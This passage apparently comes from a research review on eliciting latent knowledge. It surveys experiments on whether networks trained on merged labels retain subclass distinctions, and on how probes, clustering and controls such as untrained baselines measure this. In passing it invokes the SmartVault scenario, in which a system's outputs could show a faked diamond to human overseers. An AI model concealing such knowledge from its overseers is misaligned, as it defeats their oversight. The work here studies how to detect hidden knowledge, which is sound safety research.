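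For MNIST, they merged the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 and again used ten units. The teacher's error on the two labels was 0.73%. A student's error was 1.57% without a teacher, 1.23% with ordinary distillation and 0.93% with the ten units. They published pictures of the digits sorted by unit but did not report how many were grouped with others of the same digit.

In an informal re-implementation, cybertronai's *MNIST-2x5 subclass distillation*, student networks recovered the ten digits with an average accuracy of about 74% over five random starts, ranging from 67% to 83%. It used a simpler network and a different auxiliary loss from the original paper. According to its page, the original paper achieved over 95%, but Müller and colleagues do not report that figure. One term of the re-implementation's auxiliary loss rewards assigning each image to a single unit. When the weight on that term was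 too high, each group collapsed to one unit and recovery fell to 21%. The experimenter tried eight weights and chose the one that gave the highest accuracy on the true digits. The operators of the SmartVault could not tune the loss this way, because they would not have the true labels.

The last data set, Criteo, records whether people clicked on advertisements. Students reached 71.6% accuracy with either kind of distillation, but they learned faster from the subclass units, and reached higher accuracy with them when trained on only a tenth of the data. The units evidently carried useful information, but Criteo has no known subclasses to compare them with.

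### Whether spare outputs need a reward

The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that a network won't reliably use an available output to make a distinction unless training rewards it. The extra units alone did not improve performance on the two labels, so the main task did not reward using them. The network still used some of them, since 39.3% is well above 20%.

Another MNIST experiment shows that outputs can carry a distinction that training does not directly reward. Müller and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's relative probabilities within each group of five units, without any information about which group was more likely. Adding the same number to all five logits in one group could change which group wins but would leave this loss unchanged, so the loss did not determine the student's answer to the two-label question. The student still got that question wrong on only 2.06% of images.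 A plausible explanation is that for a picture of a 3, the teacher's probabilities peaked at one unit in the correct group and were flatter in the other. A student that reproduces the peak with one high logit will tend to favour the correct group.

Rewarding the network for using the outputs can also fail to produce the distinction. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (Grcić, Gadetsky and Brbić, 2024) introduces FALCON, a method for recovering subclasses from merged labels. Like Müller's teacher, FALCON adds up the probabilities of fine units to get the probability of each merged label, but it also learns which units belong to which label. It alternates between training the network with this assignment fixed and solving for the best assignment with the network fixed.

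Grcić and colleagues show that the loss on merged labels has the same derivative with respect to the probability of every unit under the correct label. This agrees with the formula above because the softmax multiplies the common derivative by each unit's probability. Since that loss can't separate subclasses, they added three terms. The first rewards the network for assigning an image and its 20 nearest neighbours under the same merged label to the same unit. The second rewards confident choices, and the third rewards equal use of all the units.

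They tested the terms on CIFAR-100, using its standard grouping of 100 classes under 20 labels. Each label covers five classes, so guessing within the correct label would again give 20%. A network trained on all 100 class labels reached 74.5%.

| Training loss | Accuracy on the 100 classes (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 59.6 |
| Without the merged labels and the confidence term, which depends on them | 51.0 |
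| Without the neighbour and confidence terms | 22.9 |
| Without the equal-use term | 18.7 |

The 22.9% is barely above chance, although training still rewarded equal use of the units. This may be partly because the equal-use term depends only on the average prediction. A network can satisfy it by dividing every image's probability evenly among five units, without separating the subclasses. Müller's auxiliary loss prevents this by comparing images with one another. Rewarding equal use also works against rare subclasses, and Grcić and colleagues say that extremely uneven data would need a different term.

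Merging the labels in more than one way can supply part of the reward. Grcić and colleagues labelled half the CIFAR-100 training images with the standard groups and half with groups of their own, so that some classes with a shared label in one half had different labels in the other. Accuracy was 56.0% and 56.6% after training on each half alone, and 61.5% after training on both. Training on both used twice as many images, but when the number of images was kept equal, accuracy was still 7% higher with both groupings than with the second alone.

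### Revealing a separation or training it in

Müller's auxiliary loss acts throughout training and can change every layer, so the 64.6% has at least two possible explanations. The network might have separated cats from aeroplanes in its hidden layers without the loss, which then brought that separation to the outputs. Or the loss may have created some of the separation. The extra units would be a way to elicit what an ordinary merged-label network represents only if the first explanation is correct.

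To distinguish these explanations, one could train a network on the two labels alone, freeze everything below the output layer, and then train only the ten output units with both losses. Müller and colleagues did not report this experiment. If ten-class accuracy stayed near 64.6%, the two-label training would already have produced the separation. A linear probe for the ten classes on the same frozen network would show how much information about them was available in total.

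Their comparison with invariant information clustering, a method that uses no labels, gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. That method reached 57.6% on the ten classes, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points over repeated runs. Müller's result was 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The networks and losses differ, but a training signal that rewards good groups can evidently produce much of this separation without a classifier to elicit it from.

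FALCON's results support the same suspicion, since it reached 51.0% without the merged labels. All the image networks in that comparison started from weights trained by MoCo v3, a method that learns from unlabelled images, and FALCON used the same features to find nearest neighbours. Those features probably separated many subclasses before the network was trained on merged labels. In a test on blood cells, the network started from random weights and recovered 83 cell subtypes from 27 cell types with 75.8% accuracy, against 44.9% for the best competing method. But the neighbours in that test came from raw measurements of gene activity, and the loss trained the network to reproduce those similarities. FALCON is therefore a good way to find subclasses in data but a poor test of what a merged-label classifier already represents.

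Leaving the classifier unchanged avoids the problem. Loo and colleagues found the directions in which a frozen teacher's last-layer representations varied most within each label, and used them to create artificial subclasses for a student to learn. In all six of their tests with two merged labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these students were 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than students of teachers trained by Müller's method. The ordinary teachers apparently already contained structure at least as useful as what Müller's auxiliary loss produced. Teachers trained with that loss were also 0.1 to 2.8 points less accurate than the ordinary ones in all six tests, which suggests that the loss changed more than the outputs, though the smallest gaps may be chance.

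Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations*, also studied a classifier after training, using recordings such as hand movements and the sound of insects' wings. They merged the odd-numbered classes into one label and the even-numbered classes into another, then trained a classifier on the two labels. For each recording, they computed a saliency map, which scores how much each moment influenced the classifier's output. They then clustered the recordings with and without the maps, using the clustering without them as a baseline for what the input alone supplies.

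They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for a perfect match. Adding the saliency maps raised the score from 0.511 to 0.773 for one merged label of hand movements, and from 0.018 to 0.233 for one of insect sounds. The score rose for five of the six merged labels and was almost unchanged for the sixth. The classifier therefore seems to have used different parts of the recording for different subclasses, even when it gave them the same label. Maps from an untrained network would have been a useful check, since they also depend on the input.

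Naming the clusters was harder. Bohne and colleagues gave a language model the average recording from each cluster and asked it to choose among written descriptions of the true classes. It correctly identified 10 of the 27 subclasses with the maps and 7 without them. *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (2025) avoids the naming problem by training a network on merged labels and then fitting a classifier to a few labelled examples of each subclass. This works only if someone can recognise the subclasses well enough to label the examples.

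## Merged labels that follow natural categories

The CIFAR-10 experiments gave aeroplanes the same label as dogs, or as cats and deer. Labels used in practice usually cover things that look alike, such as different kinds of bird. A network can learn what birds have in common without learning to tell one kind from another, so its hidden layers may distinguish the kinds much less clearly, or not at all.

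### The same images, grouped in two ways

*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) compares natural and arbitrary merges on the same photographs. The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The BREEDS benchmarks group some of these classes into broader categories whose members have something visual in common. The paper's main data set, entity-13, has 13 merged labels, including "bird", "garment" and "furniture", with four ImageNet classes under each. The other two data sets, living-17 and nonliving-26, also have four classes per label.

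They trained networks on the merged labels alone, recorded the activations for new images at many layers, and clustered the images of one merged label at a time. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose union adds least to the scatter within clusters. They set the number of clusters to the true number of subclasses multiplied by a factor between 1 and 10, so the method again relied on some information about how many subclasses there were.

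They scored the clusters in two ways. Purity names each cluster after its most common subclass and counts the share of images that match the name. A cluster of six robins and four owls has six correct images out of ten. However, purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, and reaches 1 when every image has a cluster to itself. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for chance matches:

AMI = (I - E[I]) / (½(H_U + H_V) - E[I])

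Here, I is the mutual information between clusters and subclasses, which measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its subclass. E[I] is the average of I for random clusters of the same sizes. H_U and H_V are the entropies of the clusters and the subclasses, and their average is an upper bound on I. AMI is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match.

The clusters were poor with natural labels. In a preliminary test on the last-layer representations of VGG-16, purity was 0.368 for entity-13, 0.364 for living-17 and 0.377 for nonliving-26. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so randomly dividing each label's 200 images into four equal clusters would give a purity of about 0.31. VGG-16's last layer is not its best for clustering, so these figures understate what the network retains, but AMI was also low at every layer Nguyen and Kornblith examined.

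They then assigned the 52 subclasses of entity-13 to the 13 labels at random, still four to each, and trained new networks. AMI rose substantially across the layers of both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, usually most near the end of the network. Shuffling living-17 had the same effect. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that when the subclasses under a label have little in common, the simplest way to predict the label may be to learn separate features for each subclass and combine them.

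The arbitrary labels were harder to learn, as the accuracies on the 13 merged labels show (in per cent, averaged over three runs):

| Network | Natural labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 88.3 |
| VGG-16 | 86.3 | 76.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 81.3 | 72.6 |

Shuffling changes the clustering task as well as the training. The method has to separate four kinds of bird under a natural label, but under a shuffled one it might have to separate a bird from a chair, a coat and a truck, which would be easier even if training had no effect. The gains in early layers are probably partly due to this easier task, while the larger gains near the end of the network suggest that training contributed too. Testing both groupings on an untrained network would show how much training contributed.

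### Layers, architectures and repeated runs

A layer that works well for a linear probe may not work well for clustering. In ResNet-50, the accuracy of probes trained on the correct subclass labels rose almost steadily with depth. Clustering also improved on the whole, but its scores rose and fell between layers of the same block. As with VGG's distance tables, a probe can use a slight difference that barely affects distances. In VGG-16, clustering worked best at the first of the three final fully connected layers. With batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, the best clustering score came at an earlier layer but was no higher.

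The vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information across them, gave worse clusters than ResNet-50 on both versions of entity-13. With shuffled labels it also did worse than VGG-16. Its clusters may have been weaker partly because it had learned its own task less well. The table shows it about 11 points behind ResNet-50 on natural labels and 16 points behind on shuffled ones, although Nguyen and Kornblith describe the ResNets in this comparison as performing similarly.

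Repeated runs of the same network produced similar AMI scores but very different clusters. For most layers, the adjusted Rand index between the clusters from two runs was low. But in the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled labels, the runs agreed much better and the clusters matched the true subclasses better.

This suggests a check that requires no correct labels. If networks trained from different random starts divide the images differently, no single division is a reliable record of what the networks have learned. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence for a division. With natural labels, runs of VGG-16 agreed most at the first convolutional layer, which responds to simple local patterns and is a poor place to find the subclasses.

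### Bicycles, motorcycles, crabs and lobsters

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 standard labels of CIFAR-100, which group similar classes, and plotted the last-layer representations of each label with t-SNE. Under the label "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Under "non-insect invertebrates", crabs and lobsters were mixed, and the other three subclasses were more distinct. The subclasses separated much better when the researchers merged the 100 classes into 20 labels at random.

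The network may still have represented the difference between a crab and a lobster, even though the two are tangled in the drawings. A two-dimensional drawing can hide a separation that exists in the full representation, and Yang and colleagues judged this comparison by eye. Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) report numbers for natural merges in *Grafit*. As a baseline for their own method, they trained a ResNet-50 on merged labels with the usual cross-entropy loss, then classified each test image by the true subclasses of the training images with the most similar representations.

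| Data | Merged labels | Subclasses | Guessing within the correct label (%) | Baseline (%) | With instance loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 20.0 | 71.8 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 127 | 1,000 | 12.7 | 54.7 | 69.1 |

The baseline scores far above chance, so the network evidently kept much of the subclass information when trained on natural labels. The last column shows the full *Grafit* method, which adds an instance loss that rewards the network for giving altered copies of the same picture similar representations. It also changes how the network learns the merged labels. Its higher scores, especially on ImageNet, show that ordinary training on merged labels missed detail that the network could have learned from the same pictures.

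Training choices greatly affect the results. An earlier baseline with the same 20 CIFAR-100 labels scored only 54.2%, and Touvron and colleagues credit their stronger training procedure for the improvement. The choice of loss may also matter, since the subclasses became harder to distinguish during Xue and colleagues' contrastive training.

These results are compatible with the BREEDS clusters. Touvron and colleagues classified the test images using the correct subclass of every training image, and ELK has no such labels. Natural merges often leave a distinction that can be recovered with correct labels but that clustering does not find.

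### Why a shared feature can crowd out the others

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) analyses how a network comes to neglect subclasses. In its mathematical model, an image is a set of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to every subclass of the merged label, about as many contain a feature specific to the image's subclass, and the rest are noise. The features are at right angles to one another and equally strong. There are two merged labels, and the network has one trained layer of neurons that respond to patches.

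At the start of training, a few neurons happen to respond to each feature. Hong and colleagues call these neurons the feature's detectors. The detectors of common and subclass features begin with about the same strength. Training strengthens a detector whenever its feature appears in an image that the network doesn't yet classify with full confidence. If a label has k equally frequent subclasses, the common feature appears in k times as many images as any one subclass feature, so its detectors grow about k times as fast.

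Suppose the label "bird" covers four species with 100 images each. All 400 images show a beak, and each species has its own plumage. Let a be the response of the beak detectors and b the response of the detectors for one species' plumage. Both start near zero. Only a quarter of the images show that plumage, so a training step that adds 0.04 to a adds 0.01 to b, and a stays four times as large as b.

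The score for "bird" is a + b. Suppose the score for the other label stays at zero. When the score for "bird" reaches 5, a is 4 and b is 1. The probability of the correct label is then 1/(1 + e^-5), or about 0.993. The size of each update is proportional to one minus this probability, so the updates are now about a seventy-fifth of their original size. Training has nearly stopped, although the plumage detectors are still weak. With 99 species instead of four, a would be 4.95 and b only 0.05.

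If the merged label covers a bird, a chair, a coat and a truck instead of four birds, the subclasses have no common feature, so each subclass's own detectors have to bring the score to 5. These detectors end up five times as strong as the plumage detectors did, and training takes longer because each detector grows on only a quarter of the images. This fits the shuffled version of entity-13, where the labels were harder to learn and the subclasses easier to find. Yang and colleagues' theorem about four clouds of points also concerns this case, because two clouds with the same label share no feature.

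The proof by Hong and colleagues requires the number of subclasses to grow with the number of input dimensions. The network's response to subclass features then shrinks towards zero, and it often misclassifies new images that lack the common feature, such as a close-up of fur with no ears in view. A network trained on the subclass labels learns both kinds of feature and classifies such images correctly. Four or five subclasses per label, as in BREEDS and CIFAR-100, may be far too few for this limit to apply. A linear probe can also detect a weak response by multiplying it by a large weight. In the example, a probe could easily detect a response of 1 against noise of 0.1, but it would have difficulty detecting a response of 0.05.

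Very broad labels come closer to the theorem's conditions. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) trained a network on ImageNet with only 11 labels, each covering about 90 of the original classes on average. That network was worse at matching images of the same original class than a network trained to recognise individual images without labels. Combining the two kinds of training worked better than either alone. The nearest image then belonged to the correct original class 51.4% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the network trained without labels.

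Hong and colleagues also assume that every training image contains the common feature. They acknowledge that this assumption exaggerates the effect, but they expect classifiers to learn rarer features slowly even without it. If some training images lacked the beak, the classifier could identify those birds only by their plumage, so its plumage detectors would keep growing after it had learned to classify the ordinary images.

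A natural label can therefore still contain a subclass with its own strong clue. Nguyen and Kornblith describe an earlier study of chest X-rays in which clustering a network's activations revealed a large group of patients with chest drains under the label for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so its presence predicts the label very well but is useless for diagnosis.

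### When classification recovers the underlying factors

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that, under certain conditions, a classifier trained only on class labels recovers all the factors that generated its images, up to a linear map. A linear probe could then read any of those factors that varies linearly.

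In their model, each image comes from a vector z on a sphere, whose coordinates describe properties such as colour and position. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and the vectors of its images are distributed symmetrically around it with density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩), where ⟨v_c, z⟩ is a dot product and κ sets how tightly the vectors gather around the centre. Different vectors always produce different images. There must be many classes with well-spread centres, and the classifier must reach the lowest possible cross-entropy loss.

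The reason is fairly simple if all classes are equally common. A classifier with the lowest possible loss gives the true probability of each class, and for two classes c and c′ these satisfy

log(p_c / p_c′) = κ⟨v_c - v_c′, z⟩.

The left-hand side is a linear function of the network's last-layer representation, and the right-hand side is a linear measurement of z. With enough classes in enough different directions, the measurements determine z completely. But K labels give at most K - 1 independent measurements, so two merged labels determine z along only one direction, and 13 labels along at most 12.

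This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues, because the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues study two labels with many subclasses, while Reizinger and colleagues require many labels that together span all the factors. In Hong's model, the common feature determines the label, so a network can predict the label with near certainty from that feature alone. In Reizinger's model, the classes overlap, and the lowest loss requires exact probabilities, which depend on every factor that makes one label more likely than another. Hong and colleagues also follow a network through a limited period of training from small random weights, whereas Reizinger and colleagues describe the best possible solution without showing that training reaches it.

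Merging labels can also break the assumption of one centre per class. If a label covers aeroplanes and dogs, with centres v_a and v_d, its probability is proportional to exp(κ⟨v_a, z⟩) + exp(κ⟨v_d, z⟩). The logarithm of this sum is not linear in z, so the argument no longer holds. A natural label whose subclasses lie close together fits the single-centre assumption better.

The theorem is of limited use for ELK because the factors it guarantees in the last layer can also be calculated from the logarithms of the output probabilities, using the same equation. It doesn't guarantee that the layer contains distinctions that can't be recovered from the probabilities.

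### Natural and mixed groupings in recent experiments

In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) studied when a network that has to predict merged labels does better if it trains on the original subclass labels. The probability of a merged label is then the sum of its subclass probabilities.

The loss on subclass labels is the loss on the merged label plus a penalty for uncertainty among the subclasses it covers. Suppose the merged label "animal" covers "dog" and "cat", and a network gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The subclass loss is -log 0.6, or about 0.5. About 0.1 of this is the loss on the merged label, -log 0.9, and the other 0.4 is the penalty for uncertainty between dogs and cats, -log(0.6/0.9). Training on merged labels removes the penalty, so the network separates dogs from cats only if that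 helps lower the loss on the merged label.

Whether it helps depends on what Pirovano and colleagues call boundary redundancy, the extent to which subclass labels require boundaries that the merged labels do not. They merged cats, dogs, cars and trucks from CIFAR-10 in different ways. A network can separate animals from vehicles by detecting wheels and paws, so the boundary between cats and dogs is redundant. To separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, it has to distinguish cats from dogs and trucks from cars, which is most of what it would need to learn to tell all four classes apart.

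In small networks with 30 hidden neurons, training on subclass labels never improved accuracy at separating animals from vehicles, but it consistently improved accuracy for the mixed grouping. For an intermediate grouping, subclass labels helped only when training data was scarce. The researchers then compared natural and mixed groupings of eight CIFAR-10 classes in three convolutional networks. Subclass labels were more useful for the mixed grouping in all three, although the largest, AlexNet, departed from the simple trend as parameters per image increased.

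These experiments measure accuracy on the merged labels, so they support the proposed mechanism only indirectly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, subclass labels helped less when a linear classifier could already predict the merged labels from the pixels. A network can probably learn such a grouping easily without distinguishing the subclasses. This suggests that testing a planned grouping with a linear classifier would be a useful check before a merged-label experiment.

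Merged labels can also change the overall arrangement of images in a network's representation. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet with between 2 and 64 very broad labels. They derived most of these labels from the main directions of variation in an existing network's representations. In a plot of the two main directions, the four groups were well separated in a network trained on four labels, but overlapped in the 1,000-class network from which the labels came. Networks with as few as eight labels matched human judgements of similarity between objects better than 1,000-class networks did. Keeping only the main directions of the 1,000-class representation did not reproduce the coarse-label network's similarity to brain activity. An experimenter therefore can't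 predict what a merged-label network represents by merging the outputs of a network trained on fine labels.

### Choosing merges for a test model

A testbed made only of arbitrary merges would overstate how often networks keep distinctions that don't appear in their outputs, and would make clustering look more dependable than it is, because the merged classes share no feature that a network could rely on. The overstatement is probably smaller for probes trained on correct labels, given how well Touvron and colleagues recovered subclasses from natural merges.

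The SmartVault resembles a natural merge, because a real diamond and a picture of one on a screen share the feature that makes the video look good to a human. The ripping screen in ARC's example corresponds to images in which this shared feature is missing and only a subclass feature reveals the label. An experimenter could control how many of these images appear in training and measure how many a network needs before the subclasses can be recovered from it. Training on the same photographs with natural and shuffled labels, as in entity-13, would show whether an elicitation method still works when the network can more easily predict the merged label from a shared feature than by distinguishing the subclasses.

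## Shape, colour and texture: what an untrained network already reveals

Most of the experiments described so far, including those on BREEDS, tested trained networks but did not repeat the test on untrained ones. Much of a probe's accuracy may therefore come from the images and the architecture rather than from anything the network learned. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested networks before and after training, using artificial images whose features they could control.

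### Images with independent features

Each image in Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature set shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They drew 100 versions of every combination, with the shape rotated by up to 45 degrees and placed at random, which makes 100,000 images. Their second set, named after the psychologist David Navon, has 3,250 images of a large letter built from small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

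They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify images by one feature, froze the networks, and trained linear probes on the upper layers to decode each feature. They kept some values of the other features out of training, so a colour classifier, for example, had to recognise colours on shapes it had never seen. In the Trifeature tests, each feature had seven possible values, so guessing would score 14.3%.

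A network trained to report shape is a merged-label classifier, since its label "triangle" covers triangles of every colour and texture. In the CIFAR-10 networks, detecting an aeroplane helps the network choose the label that covers aeroplanes and dogs. Detecting red does not help the shape network recognise a triangle, however, because the same colours appear under every label.

### What random weights leave readable

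A linear probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and from an untrained ResNet-50. In both architectures, shape was the next easiest and texture the hardest, though both were well above chance.

On the Navon images, probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both shape and texture with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In an untrained ResNet-50, probes reached about 25% just before the layer that averages over image positions, and slightly less after it.

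A network with random weights still produces different activations for different pictures. AlexNet's first layer computes weighted sums of the red, green and blue values in small patches. Almost any choice of weights gives a different sum for a red patch than for a blue one, wherever the object is, and much of this difference remains in later layers. Shape depends on how edges are arranged across the whole picture, so random weights probably preserve it less well.

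Accuracy fell in AlexNet's fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to 29 units for Trifeature and 95 for Navon, which may account for some of the loss. They left studying the effect of width to future work.

### How training changes what a probe can read

Training a network on a feature made that feature easier to read, unless the probe was already perfect. Features the network did not need became harder to read than in the untrained network, but probe accuracy on them stayed above chance.

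A colour probe on a shape-trained network can therefore do much better than guessing even though training has made colour less readable. The untrained baseline suggests that the probe is reading what remains of a difference that was there before training. Anyone who compared the probe only with guessing might instead conclude that the network had learned to represent colour while learning shape.

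Much of a network's initial structure seems to survive training. For each network, Hermann and Lampinen measured how dissimilar the activations were for every pair of images, then correlated these measurements between networks. A network trained on one feature resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different feature.

They also trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. When every shape had its own colour, colour was much more readable than shape after training. When every shape had its own texture, shape was more readable than texture. In both cases, the more readable feature was the one that had been easier to read before training. The other feature sometimes became less readable than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. This resembles the bird example, in which the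 beak detectors left little for the plumage detectors to do, except that here the architecture made one feature easier to read from the start.

Weaker correlations between the second feature and the label made surprisingly little difference. Training suppressed the feature by about the same amount whenever its value matched the main feature's in fewer than 90% of images. At 90%, training made it slightly more readable than in the untrained network.

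### A feature that only training makes readable

Colour is a poor test of what a network has learned, because an untrained network already reveals it. Hermann and Lampinen also studied a feature that an untrained network does not reveal, using 32-entry lists of zeros and ones instead of images. The first 16 entries contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two entries, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

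The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied the easy feature's agreement from 50%, which is uninformative, to 100%, and trained a five-layer network on 256 examples. To find out whether the network used a feature, they tested it on data in which only that feature predicted the label. The network used the hard feature when the easy one was uninformative, but it already preferred the easy one when that feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, although the hard feature was more reliable.

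In an untrained network, a probe could detect the easy feature with about 75% accuracy but did no better than chance (50%) on the hard one. After training, the easy feature was fairly detectable even when it was useless for the task. The hard feature was reliably detectable only in networks that used it.

Adding a 64-unit hidden layer to the probe and training it on 2,048 examples hardly helped it recover the hard feature from networks that did not use that feature. Probes could still read individual input entries from those networks with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept many of the inputs to the XOR without combining them.

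Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy feature and the hard one, and its pattern of distances between inputs was very similar to that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. A method based on distances, such as clustering, could therefore find the easy feature and miss the hard one, even when the network reports both.

### Shape in networks that decide by texture

A network trained on ordinary photographs can also contain a feature that has little effect on its answers. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ImageNet networks on 1,200 images that Geirhos and colleagues had made by giving one picture the texture of another. One might show a knife with elephant skin. The images have 16 kinds of shape and 16 kinds of texture, so guessing either one would score 6.25%.

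They recorded how often the network's chosen class matched the shape or the texture, then trained linear probes for both on the last convolutional layer. The figures are percentages.

| Network | Answer matches shape | Answer matches texture | Probe for shape | Probe for texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3 | 32.1 | 77.9 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.7 | 44.9 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

Probes read shape from AlexNet more accurately than texture, even though the network's answers followed texture more often. This gap has more than one cause. The probes were trained on examples from this unusual set of images, while the networks were trained only on ordinary photographs. The answers also record only the most probable class, so the full list of 1,000 output probabilities might reveal more about shape.

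Hermann and colleagues report no probes on untrained networks for these images. The Navon results suggest that such probes would have done much better than chance, so it is unclear how much of the 77.9% came from training. Shape became less readable in AlexNet's fully connected layers, and Hermann and colleagues take this as a sign that those layers remove shape information. But accuracy also fell through the fully connected layers of Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet, so training may not be the only cause. The better evidence for an effect of training is that texture became more readable in the same layers of the ImageNet network, whereas every feature became less readable in the untrained one.

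Distances and probes gave different results here too. Hermann and colleagues classified each image by its five nearest neighbours in the last-layer representation of a closely related ResNet-50. The assigned class matched the texture for 60.5% of the images and the shape for only 4.3%.

When Geirhos and colleagues asked people to name the textures, the participants were right 14.2% of the time, far less often than either probe. An experimenter knows the correct answer from how each image was made, and can therefore score a probe on a distinction that most people miss. Image experiments rarely allow this, because a human labeller can usually see the answer. However, the algorithm that made the images relies on features from an ImageNet network, so the textures may be unusually easy for such networks to represent.

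### Why a probe measures access

With S for the subclass, X for the image and H for the activations at some layer, the rule that no layer can add information that the picture lacked becomes a statement about mutual information:

I(S; H) ≤ I(S; X)

The inequality holds for random and trained weights alike, because in both cases the activations depend only on the image.

A linear probe can still become more accurate at deeper layers, because its accuracy depends on how the information is encoded as well as how much there is. Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the subclass be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The bits determine the subclass, but a linear probe trained on them with cross-entropy loss ends up with zero weights and predicts subclass 1 with probability one half in every case.

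A hidden unit can compute a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ - 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The subclass is x₁ + x₂ - 2a, so a linear probe given a and the two bits will always be right. The hidden unit does the nonlinear step that the probe cannot do, without adding any information about the subclass.

An accurate probe therefore shows that a distinction is decodable, meaning that this type of probe can read it from this layer. We also need to know how readable the distinction was before training to judge whether the network computed it, and how changing it affects the outputs to judge whether the network uses it.

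### Controls

The simplest control is to train the same probe on the pixels, which shows what a linear classifier can do without the network. A probe on the network with its random starting weights is usually harder to beat, as it was in Alain and Bengio's MNIST test, but using both controls is best. An untrained AlexNet loses information in its fully connected layers, so a trained last layer could beat the untrained last layer just by preserving what the earlier layers already made readable. A fairer test compares the trained network with the best untrained layer and repeats the comparison with several sets of random weights.

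A second kind of control checks how much the probe can learn by itself. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 9,216 values per image, and the Navon set has only 3,250 images, so a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of its training images. A test on new images may not expose this if they closely resemble the training images.

Arbitrary labels can test for this. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026), a blog post about the language model Gemma 3 1B, shuffles the training labels and retrains the probe as a control. The difference between accuracy with real and shuffled labels is called selectivity, a measure Leung credits to Hewitt and Liang (2019). For a probe that distinguished positive from negative adjectives, selectivity peaked at 0.73. Accuracy with real labels was 100%, so the shuffled probe must have scored about 27%, when guessing would score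 50%. The peak was therefore partly luck, which is unsurprising with 48 test prompts.

Shuffling every label separately is also a weak control, because a probe of any size will usually score near chance when nothing it learned applies to the test items. A stronger control for Trifeature would be to label each of the 1,000 combinations of shape, texture and colour by coin toss, giving all 100 versions of a combination the same label. If a probe trained on some versions reached 85% accuracy on the others, it could evidently learn many arbitrary labels, and 90% accuracy on a real distinction would be less impressive.

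Restricting the probe's complexity addresses the same problem. A probe with a hidden layer can compute an XOR itself, so its success would not show that the network had computed it. When a more powerful probe fails, as in Hermann and Lampinen's test with 64 hidden units, the result is more informative because it suggests that the distinction is missing or very hard to extract.

Leung's main experiment shows why the baseline matters more than the final accuracy. A probe for the adjective's polarity was already perfect on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer. Leung then defined sentiment as the XOR of the adjective's polarity and the presence of "not", so that "not terrible" counts as positive. A probe for this label scored 50% on the embeddings and 100% by the eighth layer. Leung did not test a copy of Gemma with random weights, where a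 probe might also have been able to read some of the XOR.

None of these controls shows that the network uses the distinction. For that, the experimenter has to change something and watch the outputs. Hermann and Lampinen changed the data, by making one feature useless at a time. It is also possible to change the activations directly. Let u be a vector of length 1 in the direction the probe reads, h the activations for an image, and m their average over all images. Replacing h with

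h - (u·(h - m))u

gives every image the average value along u and leaves the other directions alone. If the network then makes many more mistakes on its own labels, it was probably using something in that direction. The experimenter should also remove a few random directions for comparison, since almost any large change to the activations may do some damage. A lack of damage is harder to interpret because the network may represent the same distinction in other directions as well.

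If a merged-label classifier's outputs completely conceal a distinction, the final map does not use it, so intervening in the last layer reveals nothing that can't be read from the weights. It is more useful to intervene in an earlier layer, where the distinction may still affect how the network arrives at the merged label.

### Two probes with 90% accuracy

In this invented example, one network sorts pictures into hats and shoes, and each label covers equal numbers of red and blue items. A probe reads the item's colour from the network. A second network sees pairs of symbols printed in red or blue. One label covers red pairs that match and blue pairs that don't, and the other covers the rest. A probe reads whether the symbols match.

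Guessing would score 50% in both cases. The last two rows show how often the network's own label changes when the experimenter moves the activations at a middle layer.

| Invented result (%) | Hats and shoes: colour | Symbols: match |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | 90 | 90 |
| Probe on the pixels | 88 | 51 |
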